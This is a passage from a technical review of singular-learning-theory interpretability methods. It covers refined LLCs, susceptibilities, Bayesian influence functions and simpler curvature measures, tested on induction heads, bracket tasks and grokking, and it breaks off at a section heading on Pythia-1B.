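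- **Composition scores.** These measure how strongly a second-layer head, in deciding where to attend, reads from the directions that a first-layer head writes to. The scores between the two layers' multigram heads rose together during LM4.

Path patching is the most important of these checks because it intervenes on the proposed connection. Composition scores show only that the weights are aligned, and a pattern could move between layers without the two heads interacting. But path patching was applied to only one second-layer head, on artificial sentences, so it is stronger evidence for a connection used for nested brackets than for a general multigram circuit.

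The LLC evidence that prompted the search is also ambiguous. Once the two-layer model predicts better than the one-layer model, its weights are no longer near a minimum of the divergence between the two models. From then on, the estimate for a head can fall because the loss slopes, even if the head has lost no information. The slope doesn't obviously explain why the first-layer estimates fell as the second-layer ones rose, but checking it for each head would make the case stronger.

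The discovery therefore shows that refined LLCs can suggest where to look, but interventions were needed to confirm what was there. Jesse Hoogland, a co-author, gives a similar account in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, an interview with Filan (2024). He treats the apparent movement of information between layers as a starting point for further tests and adds that "we still don't fully understand this model".

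### Confirmation and prediction in one architecture

Hoogland and colleagues had already identified the two previous-token heads and the two induction heads, so the clustering confirmed their result. The new findings were the specialization of head 1:6, the order in which the induction heads formed, and the link between the multigram heads. In each case, another method provided at least partial support.

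However, these were predictions about what another measurement would show in a training run that had already finished. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurs. A researcher could turn the clustering into such a test by cutting off every curve at step 6,500, before the previous-token heads appear, and trying to pick out the future induction heads in new runs. Wang and colleagues used curves from the whole of training, including the period after the heads had formed.

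Nearly all of this evidence comes from one small architecture with no MLP layers, which later work often reuses. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies the same trained model and takes its head types from the earlier work, so its agreement with that work is not independent confirmation. One architecture is enough to show that refined LLCs can distinguish types of heads, but not how often they would fail to do so in other architectures.

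The conference version of Wang and colleagues' paper includes one check on a larger model, Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters and MLP layers. They compared each head's estimate on code with its estimate on general text. In one layer, the comparison picked out the model's only previous-token head. In the next, it separated a group of heads, and attention scores then identified all but one of them as induction heads. These results are encouraging for claim (d), that the LLC can locate a circuit, but they again concern the induction circuit, which researchers already knew how to find.

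## Testing susceptibilities and influence measures

A refined LLC describes one component on one dataset, while a susceptibility shows how that component's measurement would change if the data changed slightly. Researchers can compute a susceptibility for a single token in a single context, and can test its predictions by retraining the network on different data.

### A derivative that needs no retraining

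Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied susceptibilities to the parts of a language model. They start from the local posterior that the LLC estimator samples. Let φ be any quantity that depends on the weights, and let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over that posterior. Now replace a small share h of the data with another kind of data, on which the loss is L′. The loss becomes L + hΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L, and the average of φ becomes

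⟨φ⟩ₕ = ⟨φ e^(−nβhΔL)⟩ / ⟨e^(−nβhΔL)⟩

The averages on the right are over the original posterior. Differentiating at h = 0 gives −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ from the numerator and nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ from the denominator. The susceptibility is this derivative divided by nβ:

χ = −(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The covariance involves only the original posterior, so one set of SGLD draws is enough to estimate the response to many changes in the data. These draws have the same faults as the ones used to estimate the LLC.

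For an attention head, Baker and colleagues define φ as the excess loss when only that head's weights vary. Multiplying the average of φ by nβ gives the head's refined LLC estimate, so the susceptibility is closely related to how fast that estimate changes as the data shift. They differ because φ always uses the original loss, while an LLC on the new data would use the new loss.

Suppose the sampler returns four draws of one head's weights:

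| Draw | Excess loss φ | Loss on token A | Loss on token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The covariance of φ with the loss is 0.04 for token A and −0.03 for token B. Its covariance with the loss on the whole dataset is 0.01, which equals the variance of φ. The susceptibilities are therefore −(0.04 − 0.01) = −0.03 for A and −(−0.03 − 0.01) = 0.04 for B.

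We can check the first value by changing the data. At nβ = 10, giving token A an extra 1% of the data multiplies the probabilities of the four draws by about 1.04, 1.02, 0.98 and 0.96. The average of φ falls from 0.200 to 0.197, and dividing this change by nβh = 0.1 gives −0.03.

Baker and colleagues read a negative value as expression, meaning the head helps predict the token, and a positive value as suppression. Both readings are correct in the example, because damage to the head raises the loss on token A and lowers it on token B. But susceptibility is measured relative to the average token, so a token whose loss has a covariance of 0.005 with φ would get a susceptibility of +0.005 even though the head helps predict it. A small positive value can therefore mean that the head helps less than usual, not that it suppresses the token.

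### Separating the induction circuit

A response matrix collects these numbers, with a row for each token in context and a column for each head. Principal component analysis (PCA) breaks the matrix into components, each pairing a pattern across tokens with a pattern across heads, and orders them by how much of the variation they explain. If all heads responded to tokens in the same way, a single component would describe the matrix, so later components describe how the heads differ.

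Baker and colleagues built such matrices for the two-layer, 3-million-parameter transformer whose heads Wang and colleagues had classified by ablation. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, standardized each head's values and analyzed the two layers separately. The first component was nearly the same for every head and explained 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the induction circuit's previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which had positive loadings, from all other heads, which had negative ones. Across tokens, the second component contrasted word endings with induction patterns, which are repeated pairs of tokens that rarely occur together otherwise.

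The PCA did not use the head labels, so they provide a fair test. If all mixed sign patterns were equally likely, and a pattern and its reverse counted as one, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 127 in each layer. The separation also held in three more training runs, in which the circuit occupied different heads. This is better evidence for claim (d), that the geometry can locate a circuit, than clustering the refined LLC curves, because the PCA does not require choosing a number of groups and it separated the first-layer heads correctly in every run.

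The division into components is less stable. When Baker and colleagues analyzed whole-dataset susceptibilities over training, the second component contrasted one previous-token head, 0:1, with the second-layer multigram heads, and the induction heads stood out only in the third. That analysis still distinguished induction heads from multigram heads but did not group the circuit's parts together. In the main analysis, the third component had positive loadings on five heads, three of which Wang and colleagues had linked to brackets. Baker and colleagues describe this match as less clear.

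The very large first component may come partly from how the covariance is computed. The estimates of ⟨φΔL⟩ and ⟨φ⟩ use draws in which only the head's weights vary, but the estimate of ⟨ΔL⟩ uses draws in which every weight varies. This adds a term to the susceptibility equal to the head's average excess loss multiplied by how much more ΔL rises when every weight varies than when only the head's weights do. For a given token, the rise in ΔL when every weight varies is the same for every head, so the extra term could create a response that all heads share.

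It could also explain an odd result in the same model. Wang and Murfet (2026) report in *Patterning* that before standardization, every head, including the induction heads, has a positive susceptibility to induction patterns. Taken literally, a positive sign would mean that induction heads suppress induction. The second component is more informative because it compares heads with one another.

For heads 0:0 and 1:2 on two datasets, Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the increase in its loss when they ablated the head by setting its output to zero. They conclude that susceptibilities carry information that ablation doesn't. They may be right, but the result also means that a large susceptibility is not a reliable sign that a prediction depends on a head. Neither head belongs to the induction circuit, and the shared response dominates the raw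 values. A better test would compare ablation with the second component for the induction heads.

### Speeding up and preventing induction heads

Wang and Murfet tested whether the second component identifies the training data that the circuit needs. They collect the average of φ for every head in a list μ. A small change dh in the data then shifts the list by

dμ = χ dh

Here χ is the response matrix, now with a row for each head. Solving the equation backwards gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in the heads. If the desired change is a single component's pattern across heads, this smallest change is a reweighting of the data along the same component's pattern across tokens.

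Wang and Murfet computed the second component's value for each training token in the original model, where large negative values marked induction patterns. They then trained new models with the same architecture, multiplying the loss on tokens with values below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4. The multiplier returned gradually to 1 for values between −2 and 0. They trained four models at each setting for about 20,000 steps and measured the outcome with attention scores.

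| Multiplier | Induction heads | Variance explained by the second component, one seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 | usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | earlier and stronger than at 1 | 2.88% |
| 4 | earlier and stronger than at 1, often three | 2.16% |

Previous-token heads showed a similar pattern. In the models with a multiplier of 0, the susceptibility to induction patterns was about a tenth of its usual size. The variance explained by the second component also fell sharply when the circuit was missing, but did not rise with more induction heads. This measure might therefore show whether the circuit is present, but not how strong it is.

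This is the most direct test so far because Wang and Murfet changed the circuit's formation instead of only observing it. The unweighted models rule out retraining itself as the cause, but the experiment has no control that reweights the same number of tokens chosen another way. Removing repeated patterns from the training loss would probably prevent induction heads however the patterns were found, and a simple search for repeated pairs might have worked just as well. Selecting tokens with such a search, or along the third component, would show whether the susceptibilities add anything.

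The intervention also had side effects. Setting the multiplier to 0 somewhat changed responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and left delimiters, and all the reweighted models had a higher loss on the original data. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once. The measurements came from a model that already had the circuit, so a method for steering an unknown circuit would have to work from earlier checkpoints.

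### Choosing between two bracket algorithms

Wang and Murfet's second experiment tests the LLC more directly. They used a task that Li and colleagues had designed in 2025, in which small transformers classify sequences of up to 40 brackets as correct or incorrect. (Researchers have studied a different bracket task in Pythia-1B.) Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

- Nested accepts a sequence only if every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match and none are left open.
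- Equal-Count accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing brackets.

The rules give different answers for sequences such as "())(", which has equal counts but is not nested, so Li and colleagues left these sequences out of the training data and used them as a test. A network that follows Nested rejects them all and gets a test accuracy near 1, while one that follows Equal-Count gets an accuracy near 0. Test accuracy therefore shows which rule a network follows, but not how its weights carry out that rule.

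When two solutions have the same loss, the free-energy formula favors the one with the lower LLC. With the task's 200,000 training sequences, an LLC lower by 1/2 would give a Bayesian learner odds of about 450 to 1 in favor of that solution, ignoring smaller terms. Most networks trained on the original data learned Equal-Count, but some learned the other rule, so unless the two LLCs are almost equal, training evidently doesn't follow these odds. Training might still favor the solution with the lower LLC, and Wang and Murfet tried to use this possible preference by choosing data that would raise the LLC of the unwanted rule.

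They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training sequences in 30 networks. For each sequence, they compared the average for the three networks with the highest test accuracy with the average for the three with the lowest. Two kinds of incorrect sequence stood out:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(()())))". Adding them should raise the LLC of Nested.
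- "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets are in the lead for at least as long as opening ones. Adding them should raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

Wang and Murfet generated more sequences of each kind and substituted them for ordinary incorrect ones. They measured the LLCs of 15 existing networks on each dataset, then trained 100 new networks on each, using ten random seeds and ten orderings of the data.

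| Training data | Effect on LLC estimates | Mean test accuracy of new networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.310 |
| More almost nested sequences | rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More almost equal sequences | fell for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

The first dataset had exactly the effect Wang and Murfet had predicted, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With the second, the networks shifted towards Nested as intended, but the LLC of Equal-Count fell instead of rising as predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear prediction. They attribute the smaller shift in behavior to almost equal sequences already being more common, at about 3.7% of randomly generated sequences, compared with 0.5% for almost nested ones.

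In both cases, the networks moved towards the rule whose LLC had fallen relative to the other's. The shift is far too large to be noise, and it supports the idea that the difference in LLC affects which rule a network learns. But the added examples could instead have steered early learning directly, with the LLC changing as a side effect. In an almost nested sequence, the bracket order goes wrong only at the very end, while the counts differ by two, so counting may be more useful to a network that is still learning. In an almost equal sequence, the order is wrong for much of the sequence and the counts are nearly equal, so checking the order is more useful.

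To separate these explanations, researchers could look for changes to the data that shift the two LLCs without making either cue easier to learn. They could also have someone who knows both rules pick examples without measuring anything, then compare the results.

### Clusters without a known circuit

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to a model whose circuits are mostly unknown. They computed the susceptibilities of every attention head in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, for 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text. After removing the response that all heads share, they linked each token to its nearest neighbors and found 510 clusters, each with few links to tokens outside the cluster.

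Many clusters group tokens by their role. An opening parenthesis in "f(x)" falls in a different cluster from one that introduces a multiple-choice option, and an asterisk for multiplication is separate from one that marks italics. Conversely, the letters "h", "u" and "y" share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. A language model wrote the cluster labels, which people then reviewed. Gordon and colleagues examined a random sample of 30 clusters and judged that, in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

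They then compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders trained on the larger Pythia-70M. They counted a match when a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and mostly quiet on tokens from other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match.

This is much weaker evidence than the match with the induction circuit. Interventions had shown which heads carried out induction, so a different grouping would have counted against susceptibilities. Nobody has shown by intervention that Pythia-70M computes with these autoencoder features. We can't count the unmatched half of the clusters as errors, because either method could be wrong, or both could be right about different things. Gordon and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the match rate, since several features can be active on one token while each token belongs to at most one cluster.

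The matches are also ambiguous because the two models were trained on the same collection of text, so both methods could pick up its regularities without identifying a shared mechanism. Some matches may be almost automatic. For example, one cluster consists of the word "will" in varied contexts, and any feature that responds to that word would probably match it. Groups based only on the token and its predecessor would provide a useful baseline.

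The same problem affects the evidence that the clusters persist in larger models. Gordon and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the original clusters still had far fewer outside links than random groups of tokens. This is a weak comparison, because the tokens in a random group share neither a word nor a context. When they searched for clusters in the larger models from scratch, they found fewer, between 241 and 358, although larger models should recognize more patterns. They suggest several possible reasons, including that sampling is harder and that distances become noisier as the number of heads grows.

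### Influence between training examples

If φ is the loss on another example instead of a head's excess loss, the same covariance measures how one example affects another. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define the Bayesian influence of training example i on example j as

BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples. A negative value means that giving example i more weight should lower the loss on example j. Classical influence functions estimate the same effect by inverting the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. That fails in a degenerate network, where some directions have no curvature, so in practice researchers add a constant to every curvature. Kreer and colleagues show that on a quadratic loss their measure reduces to this corrected version, with the localization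 strength as the constant.

Kreer and colleagues tested the measure by retraining an image classifier 100 times on random subsets of its data and comparing the resulting losses with the measure's predictions. It did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical method. The scores varied considerably between repetitions, and in a fine-tuning test on Pythia-14M the measure did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to difficulties with sampling. Retraining shows how the data affect a network's predictions, but it doesn't test whether the measure responds to a particular circuit.

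Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, compared it with structure that researchers already understood. They predict that influence can peak during a transition. If the posterior gives probability π to an old solution and 1 − π to a new one, the covariance between two losses contains the term

π(1 − π) · (change in average ℓᵢ) · (change in average ℓⱼ)

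If both losses fall by 2, this term is 1 when the solutions are equally probable and 0.36 when one has 90% of the probability. But a sampler held close to one checkpoint may never reach the other solution, so a peak in the local estimate needn't come from this term.

Lee and colleagues first tested their influence measure on a linear network that learns the properties of objects such as dogs, cats, sparrows and pines. In 2019 Andrew Saxe and colleagues had shown mathematically that such a network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Lee and colleagues found that the dog example helped the network learn about sparrows at first, when the network treated both simply as animals, but hindered that learning once the network was separating mammals from birds. Influence peaked at the points where the network's representations split. An exact calculation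 and retraining without the dog example both gave similar curves.

The researchers also removed the dog example for only 100 epochs at a time. Removing it hurt learning about cats most around epoch 3,000 and helped most around epoch 6,000, as the influence curve had predicted. The critical period for sparrows came earlier. This is a strong test because the learning order is known exactly and the intervention checks the timing.

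For induction heads, Lee and colleagues trained a new Pythia-14M and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They measured influence between artificial sequences, each made of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. No two sequences shared a token, so shared words or phrases could not link them. During training, influence between the second halves of different sequences rose suddenly and then leveled off. Influence involving the first halves, which served as a negative control, showed no such change.

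The attention scores of the future induction heads began to rise just before the jump in influence. The two measures therefore agree closely in time, although influence alone would have revealed the circuit slightly late. The control also makes it unlikely that a general change in the network caused the jump. But this was a single training run, and the sequences were designed to reveal induction. The influence measure shows that the network has started to handle repetition in a shared way, but it doesn't identify the heads responsible.

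Lee and colleagues also gave induction patterns more weight at different times in training. This sped up the development of the induction heads significantly more when it was done as the circuit began to form than when it was done earlier. Researchers might therefore be able to use a measurement from one run to choose when to change the data in another. They could test this by fixing the timing in advance and training from new seeds.

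## Comparing the coefficient with simpler measures

LLC estimates take a lot of compute and are sensitive to the sampler's settings, so they are worth computing only if they show something that simpler measures miss. Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 GPU-hours for the LLC curve of their two-layer language model, though using fewer chains later cut this to about 2 TPU-hours per run. Timing, component identification and theoretical support need to be compared separately, because a measure that needs less compute could change at the same time as a circuit but be worse at picking out the circuit's components, or do both well with little theory behind it.

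### The simpler measures and their costs

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Computing it takes one pass over the weights and no data. Effective rank also needs no data. One common definition applies the participation ratio, used earlier to count the toy model's arrows, to a weight matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its main directions. A matrix with two equal singular values has an effective rank of 2, and one with singular values 3 and 1 has an effective rank of about 1.2.

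The other measures use the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian trace is the sum of the table's diagonal, which equals the sum of the curvatures over all directions. With 100 million trainable weights, the table would have 10¹⁶ entries, so *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls computing the trace directly infeasible. Hutchinson's estimator avoids building the table:

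1. Draw a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Differentiate the loss to get the gradient g, then differentiate the single number g·v. The result is Hv, the product of the Hessian H and v.
3. Multiply by v again to get v·Hv.
4. Repeat with new random vectors and take the average.

Suppose H is a 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 2 on the diagonal and 1 in the other two places, and each entry of v is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then v·Hv is 7 when the entries of v have the same sign and 3 when they differ. The average is 5, which is the trace of H.

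Wang and colleagues used 50 random vectors and 100 data samples to estimate each Hessian trace. They found that these settings affected little besides the noise, whereas the LLC needed careful tuning. They describe the two measures as needing comparable compute, but the 800 sampler steps in one of their LLC estimates probably take several times as much compute as 50 Hessian products.

The Fisher trace adds up the squared first derivatives of the log-probability, averaged over outputs that the model itself generates. To see how it relates to the Hessian, write p for the probability of an output and use primes for derivatives with respect to one weight. The second derivative of −log p is

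(p′/p)² − p″/p

When we average over the model's own outputs, the second term becomes the sum of p″ over all outputs. This sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1, so only the squared first derivative remains. The Fisher trace therefore equals the Hessian trace if the data follow the model's predictions. The Fisher trace is also never negative, whereas positive and negative curvatures can cancel in the Hessian trace. For example, Cullen and colleagues point out that x² − y² has a Hessian trace of zero even though it is not flat.

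The Hessian rank is the number of directions with nonzero curvature. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) calls it an intuitively reasonable measure of effective dimension. Trained networks have many curvatures that are small but nonzero, so researchers count those above a threshold. Wang and colleagues did this with a polynomial that is close to 1 above the threshold and close to 0 below it. They applied the polynomial to the Hessian and estimated the trace of the result, which takes about 100 Hessian products per random vector.

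### Rescaled weights and very flat directions

In a simple example, a single ReLU unit has a positive incoming weight w, a positive outgoing weight v, and the loss (wv − 1)². Any pair of these weights with wv = 1 gives the same function and zero loss.

| w | v | Weight norm | Hessian trace | Hessian rank | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 200 | 1 | 1/2 |

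Moving from the second pair to the first lowers the trace by a factor of 50 but doesn't change what the unit computes, the rank, or the LLC. Lžičař (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Mechanism* that adding unused weights or duplicates of existing ones also leaves the rank unchanged.

An LLC estimate is less stable than the LLC itself. The estimate would be 0.19 for the first pair of weights and 0.48 for the second, according to the quadratic formula with the settings Wang and colleagues used for attention heads.

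The Hessian also can't distinguish a direction in which the loss is flatter than quadratic from one in which the weight has no effect. If the loss is u⁴, for example, its second derivative is 12u², which is zero at u = 0, just as it would be if u had no effect. The LLC is 1/4 for u⁴ and 0 for a weight with no effect.

| Loss in u and v, at the origin | Hessian trace | Hessian rank | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
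| u² + v² | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| u² + v⁴ | 2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| u² | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| u⁴ + v⁴ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| u²v⁴ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| no dependence on u or v | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the LLC is at least half the Hessian rank. Wang and colleagues explain why this holds at any minimum. A change of coordinates splits the loss into a quadratic part, which adds half the Hessian rank to the LLC, and a remainder, which can't lower it.

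This advantage may matter little in practice. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a direction with loss u⁴ would add about 0.002 to the estimate instead of 0.25, because the localization term keeps the samples so close to zero that the loss hardly rises. If the loss were 10,000u⁴, the direction would add about 0.22. Ji and colleagues measure how much of the estimate in Pythia-1B comes from effects other than curvature. The LLC has a better theoretical foundation than any of the simpler measures, but an estimate with strong localization may behave much like a curvature measure.

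### Exact values for known solutions

For the toy model of superposition, we can compare several measures without sampling. The table uses the exact polygons that Chen and colleagues derived, and their SGLD estimates.

| Arrangement | Sum of squared weights | Effective rank | Half the Hessian rank | LLC | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7.24 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess | 7.25 | 2 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
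| Hexagon | 12.76 | 2 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The weight norm would show the change from pentagon to hexagon but almost completely miss the constant guess. Effective rank misses both changes. Hessian rank does better than the sampler because these polygons have no directions flatter than quadratic and an 18 × 18 Hessian is easy to compute exactly. Hessian rank would be less useful for squares, whose curvature is ambiguous, and for checkpoints that have not quite reached a polygon.

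On modular addition, the Hessian rank can fail to show whether a network has learned to add. Lžičař trained small networks on all pairs of numbers modulo p, with targets that gave the correct answer a high probability instead of certainty. He measured the rank of the Fisher matrix, which equals the Hessian rank at a perfect fit. It was 100 for p = 5, 294 for p = 7 and 1,210 for p = 11. These are the largest values possible, p²(p − 1), because each of the p² pairs has p probabilities that must add up to 1. Randomly initialized networks for p = 5 and 7 already had the same ranks as the trained ones.

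The exact LLC would do no better here. Ji and colleagues prove that it equals half the rank wherever the rank is constant nearby, which is the case when the rank is at its maximum. Measured against the network's own predictions, the LLC for p = 5 would therefore be 50 both before and after training. Only the size of the curvatures can differ, and the Hessian trace measures that directly. This ceiling doesn't affect Panickssery and Vaintrob's example network for p = 53, because it has only 4,332 weights but 146,068 probabilities that could vary independently. But the p = 5 case shows that the LLC, though better in theory, can be less informative than the Hessian trace when a network is large for its task.

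### Timing in grokking and regression

In an online discussion of a grokking run whose LLC estimate closely tracked test loss, a reader asked whether a measure as crude as the weight norm would work just as well. It did in several reruns with slightly different training settings, where the norm followed almost the same course as the LLC. One participant concluded that the two measured basically the same thing in this setup.

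*Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) reports a similar course for both the norm and the Hessian trace. On modular addition, the norm usually started to fall before test accuracy began to rise quickly, while the trace fell continuously. An early fall may be an advantage, since the circuit in Nanda and colleagues' network also began to grow long before test accuracy improved. But He and colleagues' grokking run showed that the norm is not reliable across networks.

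In Cullen and colleagues' 100 grokking runs, the Hessian trace followed the LLC until the accuracies leveled off. The LLC then kept falling before it plateaued, while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network while making the remaining constrained directions steeper.

The quadratic formula shows how the trace and the LLC estimate could diverge. Suppose a network goes from ten directions with curvature 1 to two directions with curvature 10. The trace doubles from 10 to 20, but at Cullen and colleagues' settings the LLC estimate falls from 4.3 to 1.0. The two measures can provide different information, though nobody measured the circuit in these runs to check what had changed. Because the measures diverged after generalization, their difference doesn't make the LLC any better at detecting when the circuit formed.

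In the regression transformers, the measures differ more. The weight norm grew during the later stages in which the LLC fell, so the two don't measure the same thing in general. Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the Hessian trace and the largest curvature. Both rose with the LLC at first, then began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising. They began rising again at about step 120,000, while the LLC continued to fall.

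Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the Hessian measures miss three of the four stage boundaries. That count favors the LLC because they drew the boundaries from the LLC curve. The turn at step 20,000, which they do not count as a boundary, is close to a change in behavior at about step 23,000, when the model stopped improving at using the later examples in a problem to refine its answer. The training loss clearly shows two of the four boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000, without extra computation.

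In the two-layer language model, the loss shows no such boundaries. Wang and colleagues found that the Hessian trace detected the changes at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at step 6,500, when the previous-token heads began to form. The trace also kept rising after step 17,000, when the LLC had nearly levelled off. It would therefore have marked the beginning of the induction heads as well as the LLC did, but missed an earlier part of the circuit. The LLC's advantage is small, because in some of the new training runs it didn't fall at the previous-token stage either.

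The LLC has no clear advantage over simpler measures on timing. In grokking, a measure that takes almost no compute does about as well, and in the other experiments the comparison depends heavily on a standard derived from the LLC itself.

### Separating the attention heads

The evidence for the LLC is better when the task is to distinguish components. Wang and colleagues calculated the Hessian trace of each attention head by differentiating only with respect to that head's weights. Several known roles were visible in the curves:

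- The two previous-token heads had a long plateau, which ended when their connection to the induction heads was strongest.
- The current-token head stood out by the size of its trace.
- Induction head 1:7 peaked later than the other heads in its layer.
- Induction head 1:6 looked much like the heads that memorize phrases.

The refined LLC curves separated both induction heads from the memorizing heads and had clearer peaks. In the trace of head 1:6, Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether a second peak was a real event, the end of a plateau or noise.

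However, the comparison was uneven. Wang and colleagues ran four clustering algorithms on the LLC curves and repeated the analysis on three more training runs, but they judged the Hessian curves by eye in a single run. Applying the same clustering to both sets of curves would show how large the difference is.

The quadratic formula gives a reason to expect the LLC estimate and the trace to differ somewhat. A single direction can add at most about 1/2 to the LLC estimate, but it can add any amount to the trace. Suppose one head has a single direction with curvature 1,000 and another has 20 directions with curvature 10. Their traces are 1,000 and 200, but at Wang and colleagues' settings their LLC estimates are 0.5 and 6. A few directions with very high curvature can therefore dominate the trace and make it jump between checkpoints, while the LLC estimate reflects a broader set of weights.

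Wang and colleagues call several other results inconclusive. On computer code, the trace curves were very noisy and did not change at most stage boundaries. The method may be the cause, since some earlier runs with less computation were less noisy. For the whole model, the Fisher trace had roughly the same shape as the Hessian trace. It was noisier because the model had to generate new text at every checkpoint, so they did not calculate it for individual heads.

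The Hessian rank estimates were the least informative. One used a fixed threshold of 500 and the other a threshold of 7% of the largest curvature. The two gave different curves, and neither clearly showed the known stages. The fixed threshold was probably far too high for a comparison with the LLC, because at the sampler settings used, a direction with a curvature of about 7 already adds half its maximum to the LLC estimate. Lowering the threshold that far would have required a polynomial that takes much more computation, since the largest curvatures were near 5,000. These results are therefore only weak evidence against the Hessian rank itself.

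Ablation is a stronger alternative to the LLC. It generally takes less compute than estimating the LLC, and it directly tests how much the predictions depend on a head. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on another input. Over training, the resulting damage distinguished the previous-token heads, the current-token head and induction head 1:7, but it distinguished head 1:6 less clearly. Unlike the LLC curves, it also showed that head 0:0 behaved differently from the other memorizing heads for most of training, which fits separate evidence that head 0:0 first attended mainly to spaces.

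At the end of training, the third kind of ablation and the Hessian trace both ranked the heads much as the LLC did. The traces and the LLC estimates came from very different calculations, so shared errors are unlikely to explain the agreement. But the agreement also means that the LLC isn't needed to rank the trained heads. The LLC's advantage is in the shape of its curves during training, and the evidence for that comes from one architecture.

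### What weight decay already explains

Grokking has a simpler account that doesn't use the LLC. If the circuit can fit the training data with smaller weights than the memorized solution, weight decay will favor the circuit, and the weight norm will fall as the network switches to it. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* argues that the falling norm is enough to explain the delayed generalization, because smaller weights and lower curvature make the network's predictions more robust.

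On this account, the LLC could fall as a side effect. In the example with weights w and v, weight decay would move the pair from 10 and 0.1 towards 1 and 1, and the LLC estimate would fall from 0.48 to 0.19 even though the unit still computed the same function. Some people in the online discussion thought regularization probably explained the training dynamics without singular learning theory. Another replied that the theory gives no general reason for the norm and the LLC to agree, and guessed that in grokking the simpler solution just happens to have smaller weights.

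The free-energy formula supports that reply, because the LLC multiplies log n, while the norm enters only through the prior, in a term that doesn't grow with n. That term can still matter when data is limited, as it did for the toy model's predicted switch from pentagon to hexagon.

A direct test would be to train networks without weight decay. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) does this to see how the norm behaves when nothing explicitly shrinks it, but does not estimate the LLC. The networks would have to be able to generalize without weight decay, as some of Panickssery and Vaintrob's designs often did. If the LLC fell in such networks while the norm stayed level or grew, weight decay couldn't be the explanation.

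### The missing comparison

Nobody has yet compared all these measures on a known circuit, over many training runs and with the same amount of computation for each measure. Cullen and colleagues used many seeds but did not measure the circuit. Wang and colleagues studied known heads but tested the other measures on only one run, and they estimated the Hessian rank from only three data samples and one random vector per checkpoint.

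The toy model is the easiest place to start because its Hessian is small enough to calculate exactly. Wang and colleagues recommend exact calculation to find out whether the Hessian rank could work in principle. If researchers trained a few hundred networks, many would move between polygons and many would not. For each measure, researchers could then count how often it changed at a transition and how often it changed without one.

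Modular addition would be a harder test, with restricted and excluded loss used to determine when the circuit forms. The comparison should include the training loss and the weight norm, since a measure that takes more compute has to improve on both. It could also include a measure from *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* that is related to the LLC but takes less compute. It sets 10% of the weights to zero and measures how much the output probabilities change. If each LLC estimate takes 800 gradient steps, the same compute should go to Hutchinson's estimator, which allows a few hundred random vectors, and to the polynomial for the Hessian rank, with whatever degree that budget allows. Every measure would also need the same smoothing and the same rule for detecting a change, fixed in advance.

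## Testing on a bracket-matching circuit in a billion-parameter model

According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the evidence that jumps in the LLC mark new internal structure is preliminary and comes from relatively small networks. Ji and colleagues extended the tests to the billion-parameter language model Pythia-1B. They first identified a circuit by intervening on the network, then checked whether measurements of the loss landscape agreed with it.

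### Nested brackets in Pythia-1B

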